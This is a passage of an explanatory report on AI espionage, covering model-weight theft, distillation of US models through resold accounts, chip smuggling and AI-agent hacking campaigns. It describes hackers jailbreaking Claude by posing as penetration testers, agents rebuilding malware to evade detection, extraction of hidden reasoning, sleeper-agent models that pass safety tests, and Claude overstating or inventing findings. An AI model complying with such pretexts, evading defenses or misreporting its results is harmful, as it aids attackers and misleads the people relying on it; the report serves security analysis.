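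A case in South Korea was closer to what American officials feared from Ding. In December 2025, prosecutors there charged ten people over the leak of Samsung's memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese chipmaker. One engineer had allegedly copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, which software that monitors file transfers would not detect. Unlike Zhisuan, CXMT had the factories and experienced staff to use what it received.

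### How long it takes to copy the weights

Ding's method of pasting material into a note-taking program would not work for weights, because a model can contain a trillion numbers. A thief has to copy the file itself, and its size gives the owner a chance to notice.

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second takes 8,000 seconds.

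| Outgoing speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | About 9 days |
| 1 megabit a second | About 3 months |

Many models use two bytes per weight, which doubles these times. A thief could also compress the file and accept a slightly worse model.

A thief can copy a model's weights overnight at 1 gigabit a second, but at 10 megabits a second the transfer takes more than a week, which gives the security team time to spot it. Limits on outgoing traffic can therefore protect weights even after an attacker has broken in. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun using such limits.

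Such limits are practical because a model's normal output is tiny compared with its weights. A 500-word answer takes up about 3 kilobytes. A server sending a thousand such answers a minute would need only 0.4 megabits a second, and at that speed copying out a terabyte of weights would take almost eight months. A single limit for the whole company would be far too loose. A popular service may send a hundred million answers a day, or about 300 gigabytes, so a patient thief could hide a terabyte in that traffic. The limit has to apply to each machine that holds the weights, and somebody has to watch for many machines leaking at once.

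These measures don't stop a person with physical access, since a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. They also do little to protect training methods, because an important one may fit on a page or in a researcher's memory. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of their technology, but did not reach the systems where the company builds its models.

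Weights can also leak through people who have permission to use them. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights online, and Meta could not get them back.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that developers can use to judge their defenses. Each level is defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a developer could probably stop.

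| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
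| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows a hundredfold between levels 2 and 3, and again between levels 4 and 5. State attackers also have advantages that money alone cannot buy, such as legal protection at home and the power to intercept communications.

RAND's researchers identified 38 ways to steal weights and sorted them into nine classes. Five are ordinary hacking, in which attackers run their own code on a company's machines, use stolen passwords, defeat the system that decides who may open which file, bypass the defenses entirely, or reach the data through a less protected part of the network. Two more are gaining physical access to the machines and tampering with hardware or software before the company buys it. Human intelligence, the eighth class, includes bribing or blackmailing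 employees and getting a spy hired, perhaps under a false name, as North Korean remote workers have done. The last class is specific to AI and includes attacks that use the model's own inputs and outputs.

A developer's model weights are only as secure as the least protected route to them. Strong encryption does little if an employee with the key is willing to sell it, and careful vetting of staff does not stop an attacker who exploits a flaw in the software that runs the model.

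### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that both companies were at or just below level 3. Its sources were two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not confirm the report, according to The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Level 3 should keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

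One expert, Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, adds that Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its defenses were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government hackers using advanced techniques. Because this admission goes against Anthropic's own interest, it is better evidence about that company's security than an anonymous leak.

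Rosen said that to do better, the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees handle sensitive information. These measures would all slow research. Researchers constantly load models, change them and run them again, often with software they downloaded that week. On an isolated network, someone would have to inspect that software first. A researcher without access to the weights would have to ask a colleague to run the experiment. A company that accepts these delays alone may fall behind its competitors, which is one argument for requiring every company to take the same measures. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do much more.

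Reliable public figures on the financial cost are scarce. Level 4 would mean paying for separate networks, vetted staff and constant monitoring. Level 5 would probably also require specially built hardware and guarded sites. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would require help from the government's security agencies. Rosen also wants the government to share secret threat assessments with the companies.

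### What a thief would gain

Much of a model's protection against misuse consists of filters and monitors on the developer's servers, and a thief who takes the weights can run the model without them. The model may still refuse dangerous requests, but further training can cheaply remove most of these refusals. The developer cannot see the thief's requests or cut off the thief's access.

Stolen weights also make it easier to attack the original model. A rival can test its own copy for as long as it likes until it finds inputs that make the model misbehave, then use them against everyone who relies on that model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* notes that researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models that pass safety tests and misbehave later, and warns that China could use such techniques against AI systems meant for American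 infrastructure or defense. To do that, intruders would have to change the developer's own copy, not just read it.

A shortage of chips limits how widely a thief can use a stolen model, but it hardly prevents its use. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a terabyte of weights, and a few more provide the extra memory needed to run the model. Any intelligence service could get that many. Serving millions of customers, running large numbers of AI agents, or doing the experiments needed to develop a better model would take many thousands. A spy agency that wants one excellent hacking tool would therefore gain more from the theft than a country that wants to transform its economy.

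The gain also shrinks with time. If China is about eight months behind, as American government testers estimated in the spring of 2026, a perfect theft of the best American model would give it a one-time gain of about eight months. As that model aged, China would have to steal another or catch up by its own efforts. The weights do not include the data or methods that produced them, so a country that depended on theft could end up like the Soviet engineers who copied IBM's computers. Its researchers could still learn a good deal by studying the model and training it further.

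The strongest argument for a larger gain is that AI now does part of AI research. A stolen model that speeds up the thief's research could be worth more than the months it saves directly, provided the thief has enough chips to run the experiments.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a theft of this kind in detail. In the story, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the best model of a fictional American company called OpenBrain, in February 2027. They use an insider's administrator credentials and take the weights in pieces from many servers at once. One of OpenBrain's AI agents notices the unusual traffic too late to stop the theft.

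The president retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, China's fictional leading AI company. The attacks do little damage because China has already isolated its main data center. American military and intelligence personnel join OpenBrain's security team. Even with Agent-2, China stays behind because it has fewer chips. But American leaders fear that China is only months behind, so they are reluctant to slow down when their own AI turns out to be dangerous.

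The scenario is a fictional forecast, so it is not evidence that China plans such a theft. Its assumption about security has held up well, however. In the scenario, OpenBrain is still working toward level 3 in 2026, much like the real companies in the Financial Times report. The political reaction is the least certain part. A real government might not be sure who had the weights, or might keep the theft secret, as both superpowers did with the role of Soviet pilots in the Korean War.

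### If China led

In September 2026 the China analyst Jacob Stokes discussed whether the United States would steal models from China if China took the lead. The United States has little need to now, because several of the best Chinese models are open-weight. Theft would become attractive only if Chinese developers pulled ahead and stopped releasing the weights of their best models.

The United States has the means. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, showed in 2014 that the National Security Agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and obtained source code for its products. It was looking for links between Huawei and the Chinese army, and for ways to spy through equipment that Huawei sold abroad.

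Passing stolen technology to American companies would be a bigger change. In 2014, President Barack Obama ordered US intelligence not to collect trade secrets to give American firms a competitive advantage, and in 2015 he and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would support such theft by hacking. An agency could run a stolen Chinese AI model for its own purposes without breaking Obama's rule, but it would be hard to keep government use separate from commercial use because the people best able to learn from the weights work at private companies.

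The United States might gain more from such a theft than China would, because it has more chips to run and improve a stolen model. It would also have more developers to watch. And American analysts would have to worry about the trick the CIA tried on Line X, because a Chinese company that expected thieves could leave a sabotaged model for them to find.

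## Copying US models and buying US chips through middlemen

A Chinese company that cannot steal an American model's weights can still copy some of its abilities through distillation. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, and US export controls limit which AI chips Chinese companies may buy. Chinese developers have got around both restrictions by using resellers who hide who is using a model and smugglers who hide where chips are going. Most of these middlemen appear to work for money, and no public evidence shows that Beijing directs them.

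### How one model learns from another's answers

In distillation, the rival's model is the teacher and the developer's own model is the student. Once the developer has stored the teacher's answers to its prompts, it trains the student to maximize

Σ log p(teacher's answer | prompt)

Here p is the probability that the student would give the teacher's answer to the same prompt, and the sum covers every stored exchange. Models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the logarithm for a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 1 percent, that token adds −4.6 to the total, compared with −0.7 at 50 percent. Training adjusts the student's weights in small steps to raise the total.

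A model trained on another model's answers easily picks up their style and format. It also learns methods of reasoning well if the answers spell out the steps and it is already capable enough to follow them. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported training a mid-sized model from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek's own models, chiefly R1. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by trial and error.

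Factual knowledge transfers less well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' answers about as much as ChatGPT's, but in tests the models hardly improved on tasks that the training answers did not cover. They imitated ChatGPT's confident style but lacked its factual knowledge.

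Companies also use American teacher models to filter errors out of training data and to grade a student model's attempts at hard problems, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Grading is valuable for jobs such as translating a large program into another programming language, where no simple check shows whether the result is right.

Written-out reasoning is so useful for training that American companies usually show customers only a summary of it. Anthropic's service sends back a code that its servers use to look up the full reasoning when the conversation continues. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these codes, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn the codes back into text. Alibaba used a cruder method, adding to every request an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering.

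### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Reuters reported that Anthropic wrote to US senators on June 10, saying Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts. In September, Anthropic described campaigns by seven Chinese companies.

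| Company | Exchanges reported by June 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million, April 22 to June 5 | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | None | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 in 20 days |

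The seventh company, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together. At its peak Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

Some of the counted exchanges began as ordinary questions from customers. Anthropic found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from Moonshot's Kimi model. DeepSeek did much the same with requests from selected programmers. Both companies also saved exchanges for training.

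This practice sent other people's secrets to an American company. One user, who Anthropic thinks probably had ties to the Chinese army, uploaded data from surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a person being watched was behaving abnormally. The user believed Kimi was doing the analysis. Anthropic also received working credentials through DeepSeek for a Russian government database linked to the Ministry of Defense. Anthropic shares some of what it finds with the authorities, so the copying may have given US intelligence agencies material they would normally have to steal.

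Anthropic has good evidence for who sent the requests. It matched internet addresses and payment methods, traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and found details in Moonshot's requests that fit the public profiles of senior staff. But Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for tighter export controls, and outsiders cannot check its logs. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US policy group SCSP, calls the numbers "provider-reported allegations". Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also made accusations, most recently against Moonshot.

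The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February held 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 6.4 billion in the worked examples used to train R1. It concludes that even a third of those tokens would exceed R1's examples "by orders of magnitude", but a third would be only about 8 to 21 times as large. DeepSeek, one of the three companies involved, accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges, or 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens at the same rate, fewer than in R1's examples. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to more than a trillion tokens, a large amount for any developer.

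### Transfer stations

A transfer station takes a customer's request, forwards it to an American model from an account that looks legitimate, and returns the answer. For example, the American company sees a user in Singapore or Japan rather than a developer in Beijing.

Running a service that resells access to US models takes little skill. CNAS found that most operators could rely on two free Chinese programs, One-API and New-API, which manage pools of accounts and bill the customers. Operators rent servers, many of them in Hong Kong and Singapore, and sell access through shops on Chinese online marketplaces. The leading reseller of Claude on those marketplaces has completed more than 50,000 transactions. CloseAI, which calls itself Asia's largest such service for businesses, budgets for banned accounts as an ordinary expense.

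The transfer stations' ordinary customers make the copiers harder to detect. Many people in China want help with code or translation from a model they cannot buy, and their requests go through the same accounts as requests meant for training. A company's use of a transfer station therefore does not prove that it is distilling. One network that Anthropic investigated ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned.

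The stations often charge a fraction of the official price, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Operators keep their costs down by using stolen payment cards and access keys. Some also save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers only American models and none of MiniMax's own.

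Transfer stations are proxies in the computing sense, servers that relay someone else's traffic. They also serve AI developers partly as a proxy force serves a state, by taking on the risk of exposure and letting the developer deny involvement. This relationship is much easier to manage than the one between a sponsor and a rebel group, because the developer needs only answers from the station's operator, not shared aims, and can inspect those answers at once. The operator could still cheat the developer by passing off a cheaper model as Claude or selling the same answers to a competitor.

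The Chinese state's role is less clear. A committee of the US House of Representatives found that CloseAI and another large station send traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom. Chinese law requires both carriers to cooperate with the security services, so the state could read some of that traffic. But businesses across China use these carriers, so the stations' use of them is not evidence that the government runs or supports the stations.

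### The advisory of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint warning titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and described distillation as the core of their strategy rather than a supplement to it.

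The agencies wrote that the companies had done this "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker charge than state direction, since a government can be aware and do nothing. SecureWorld points out that the agencies inferred this awareness and presented no direct evidence of state direction. Awareness is also easy to establish for 2026, because Anthropic publicly accused three of the companies in February.

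Some details in the advisory cannot be right as written. The agencies listed 12 American models that DeepSeek had supposedly used "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 the following month (Fortune, 2025), before most of the 12 models existed.

| American model on the list | Released | First DeepSeek release it could plausibly have helped train |
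|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | Updates of V3 and R1 in spring 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | Update of V3.1, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The list makes sense for V3 if the agencies meant its later versions too, since DeepSeek kept that name for a year. But this doesn't explain R1, which DeepSeek last updated in May 2025, or the period the agencies gave, because GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after the middle of the year. The agencies probably merged several campaigns into one list. The mistake weakens the suggestion that copying these models explains DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, but it doesn't show that the company is innocent.

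The agencies also called DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The agencies did not estimate what the data had cost.

The agencies also claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the model that impressed American commentators in July 2026, on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, a more capable model than Opus. Anthropic's September report does not confirm this. It says Moonshot's requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was a failed one by Z.AI. The agencies may have had other sources. American officials first made the charge in July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers complained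 that nobody had produced evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

No one knows how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. According to CNAS, measuring it would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. The think tank infers that distillation works, since competitive companies would not otherwise spend so much on it. This is a reasonable argument that distillation helps, but not that it is central to these companies' work. The case that it is central will become stronger if Chinese models fall further behind as American companies close off access, though tighter chip controls would also widen the gap.

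### The Chinese replies and the law

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. When the journal Nature published their paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied having trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained text written by those models.

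The Chinese government has answered more forcefully. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's AI development to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington punished Chinese companies for it, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, Beijing made a similar accusation against US companies (AFP, 2026, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*).

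The commerce ministry is right about the technique. Developers everywhere distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools for doing so. The American complaint is about permission, since companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic generally forbid customers to build competing models from their outputs. However, Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes distillation through a paid service as a gray area of those terms. It also raises the question of whether a model still counts as distilled from GPT if GPT only helped to build a tool that prepared its training data. Copyright is little help to the companies because American law does not normally protect text without a human author.

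Latent Space reported that many people who replied to Anthropic's February announcement found it hypocritical, because AI companies had trained their own models on the internet without asking. The criticism is fair as it applies to copying, but it doesn't excuse using stolen credit cards. CNAS says that using false or stolen credentials may violate US laws against wire fraud and computer hacking. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access. The defendants lived in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, which shows how hard such cases are to pursue. Osmonbekov (2026) noted that, as of June 2026, US export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale.

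### Blocking the copiers

The three agencies recommended that American companies look for suspicious patterns, such as new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, and share what they find. They also recommended secretly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers. According to SecureWorld, a company could reduce the depth of the reasoning, substitute a different but still correct line of reasoning, or vary the style. Copiers train their own models to reproduce the answers they receive, so poorer answers make those models worse.

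The agencies' proposal to secretly give copiers weaker answers resembles the CIA's feeding of altered technology to Soviet buyers, though the CIA's goods were designed to fail. Secrecy is necessary because copiers test the answers they receive and switch to another route when the quality drops. But an honest business that sends millions of similar requests can look very much like a copier, and because of the secrecy it would not know that it was getting worse answers.

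Anthropic now has Claude summarize its reasoning, asks some suspicious users to prove their identity, and stops new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation to make the model reveal its reasoning. Such measures can shift the copying to other models. Z.AI wanted to train its GLM 5.3 model on an American model's answers to hacking exercises. It tried Fable first and gave up because of the safeguards, then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which its employees thought less protected.

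No company sees all of a campaign spread across several services. CNAS therefore wants American companies to share coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts, as social networks do with terrorist videos. Antitrust and privacy law may hinder this, and cloud companies that resell Claude or GPT have promised not to show customers' requests to the developers. CNAS also wants the US government to add transfer stations to its export blacklist.

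In an April memo quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that models built on distillation would become less reliable as American companies got better at stopping it. But a company that has already trained on a US model's answers would keep what it had learned and lose only the chance to copy the next generation of US models.

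### Smuggled chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. The best-documented smuggling case is Operation Gatekeeper, which the US Department of Justice announced in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing company.

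According to prosecutors, the operation worked like this:

1. Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in payments that originated in China.
2. Gong's group bought chips through intermediaries, who told the sellers that the customers were in the United States or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand.
3. The chips went to warehouses in the United States, where workers removed Nvidia's labels and put on the name of a company that did not exist, "Sandkyan".
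4. The shipping papers described the chips as ordinary computer parts.
5. Yuan helped find people to inspect the relabeled goods for a logistics company in Hong Kong, and told them not to mention China.
6. After the authorities detained some of the chips, Yuan helped to work out a false story to get them released.

Other networks have used front companies and routed chips through third countries. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending 400 older Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. According to the indictment, their front company, Janford Realtor, had never handled any real estate. In a far bigger case in March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other men. A company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers over two years, and the men allegedly arranged for many of them to be sent on to China.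 They also allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers to fool inspectors.

Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips are very rough. In 2025 CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a median of 140,000. At about $30,000 a chip, Hsu's $160 million would have bought a little over 5,000, or about 4 percent of that median. The Super Micro case makes the higher figures easier to believe, because if most of those servers reached China, one buyer alone supplied roughly 60,000 chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion.

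CNAS found that the United States had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Chinese companies could also rent banned chips in foreign data centers, which reduced their need to smuggle them. In December 2025, shortly after Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia's H200 chips, prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper. The same day, President Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

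Smuggling and distillation support each other. A developer needs chips to train on the answers it collects from US models, and because American data centers compute those answers, more of the developer's own chips are free for other work. Anthropic cites this connection to argue for stricter chip controls. It says people see Chinese advances as proof that the controls have failed only because they overlook the copying.

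### Export controls reach the models

Washington had already tried to extend export controls from chips to models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licenses to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, but the Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department began restricting the use of models, not just the export of their weights. It ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates the restriction of one of them, Fable 5, to June 12, two days after Anthropic's letter about Alibaba. The timing suggests a connection, but *Sovereign by necessity* attributes the order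 to fears about hacking. Anthropic had reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if nothing crosses a border. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning. *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026) reported in July that the shutdown was temporary, and by September Anthropic was again describing Fable as generally accessible.

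A licensing rule of this kind affects honest foreign customers most, because they give their real names and addresses, while a transfer station that uses a stolen American identity looks like a domestic customer. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to protect themselves against another shutdown, partly by keeping open-weight models in reserve. The strongest open-weight models come from China, some of them from companies that Washington accuses of distillation.

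## Hacking campaigns run by AI agents

Some users tricked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, into breaking into computers. By late 2026 AI agents were doing much of the routine work in several espionage campaigns, though people still chose the targets and decided what to steal. Anthropic has described two of these campaigns, attributing one to China and linking the other to Russia. A third series of attacks relied on Artex, a free tool by a Chinese engineer, and reached US government agencies. Criminals and rival states can all use such tools, so investigators now find it harder to tell whom a hacker works for.

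### GTG-1002

Anthropic labels the groups that misuse its models "Generative Threat Groups", or GTGs. It detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts and warning victims. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins.

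The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs. The hackers connected many copies of the model to ordinary security-testing software, most of it open-source, and wrote a program to coordinate the copies. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so the hackers pretended to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defenses. Companies do pay for such penetration tests, so the same request can be honest or criminal depending on who makes it.

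| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organizations and invented the cover story |
| 2. Exploring | Cataloged the systems of several targets at once | Gave general directions |
| 3. Getting in | Looked for weaknesses and tested them | Approved the break-in |
| 4. Spreading | Collected passwords and tried them on other systems | Reviewed the passwords and authorized access to sensitive systems |
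| 5. Collecting | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| 6. Keeping records | Wrote up every step | Probably passed some of the access on to other teams |

The sorting in phase 5 is useful because spies often steal more than analysts have time to read. Other groups have since adopted it. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* that Google had found Chinese and North Korean hackers using AI to analyze stolen information.

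### How much labor the model saved

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. That would leave 10 to 20 percent for people, so the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations as before.

The company also gives times for two parts of the campaign, which produce much higher ratios.

| Task | Claude's running time | People's review time | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
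|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 6 to 1 | 120 to 1 |
| Searching and copying a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 6 to 1 | 72 to 1 |

The ratio of run time to review time for a break-in ranges from 6 to 1 (a 60-minute run and a 10-minute review) to 120 to 1 (a 240-minute run and a 2-minute review). Both extremes are unlikely, because a long run probably produces more to review. Pairing the shortest run with the shortest review gives 30 to 1, and pairing the longest with the longest gives 24 to 1.

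These ratios compare the model's running time with the time people spent checking its work. The labor saved depends on how long a skilled hacker would have needed for the same job, which Anthropic did not measure. An expert might have skipped half of what Claude tried and finished sooner, or might have needed days.

The times also imply that people did only 1 to 14 percent of the work, which is mostly below Anthropic's estimate for the whole campaign. The time people spent choosing targets and building the software presumably accounts for some of the difference. Anthropic could see the group's requests to Claude but could only estimate how long the hackers worked away from the model.

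The hackers spent some of that time checking Claude's results, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to verify every result before relying on it, which reduced the time they saved by using Claude. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

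### Doubts about the evidence

Several experts were skeptical when Anthropic published its report in November 2025. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organizations check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe attackers could get a model to do things that nobody else could. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten politicians into regulating open-weight models out of existence.

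Anthropic also had to correct its announcement. It first wrote that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which is a far less remarkable rate for a computer program.

By the autumn of 2026, other companies had recovered records of AI agents doing the same kind of work for other hackers, so the doubts about what models could do have not held up. Outsiders still cannot check the attribution to China, because Anthropic's report does not name a Chinese agency or explain how the company identified the group. Anthropic gains from such reports because it promotes Claude as a tool for cyber defense, but it also had to admit that spies had used Claude to break into government agencies.

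### GTG-20006

The second group, GTG-20006, targeted more than 20 organizations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic agrees with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard. The US and British governments attribute Midnight Blizzard to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. One GTG-20006 operator was a Russian speaker who used the name "JackPoterz".

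Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats were the most common targets, followed by drone technology. The group copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. It spent several days reverse-engineering this software and learned which components the system used, who supplied them, and what the company planned to release next. A list of suppliers would help Russia find weak points in Ukraine's drone production and improve its own drones.

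The group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and used this access to attack travelers' phones and computers. It also took over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. It stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa that had no obvious connection to the war.

AI agents took part at every stage. They researched targets, created websites and e-mails to deceive them, carried out parts of the break-ins and organized hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. In the e-mail campaigns, people intervened mostly to improve the agents' instructions. These campaigns needed less supervision than GTG-1002, whose operators approved each break-in.

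### What automatic rebuilding does to the defender's costs

GTG-20006's agents also repaired its hacking software. Security products recognize much malicious software by signatures, which are code patterns that analysts have seen before. Once a security company has a signature for a spying program, it can send the signature to all its customers, and the program stops working against them. The attacker then has to pay skilled programmers to write a new version. One discovery by a defender can therefore disrupt a spy agency's operations in many countries.

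The group's agents monitored whether security products could detect its programs. When a product detected one, the agents altered and rebuilt the program until the products no longer recognized it, then prepared the new version for use.

The faster an attacker can replace a program that defenders have discovered, the more of the time it has a working one. Suppose that defenders need ten days to find each new version, and that the attacker has no other tools. If programmers take 30 days to replace it, the attacker has a working program for 10 days out of every 40, or 25 percent of the time. If agents replace it in one day, that rises to 10 days out of every 11, or 91 percent, even though the defenders are working just as hard.

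Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, who may no longer be able to write detection signatures as fast as agents can evade them. It qualifies this with "at least in theory" and gives no figures for how quickly the agents rebuilt a program or how long the new versions went undetected.

Rebuilding a spying program is less effective against security software that watches for behavior, because the program still has to collect passwords or send files out of the network. GTG-20006 also depended on access to Claude, which let Anthropic study its work and shut it out.

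### Artex

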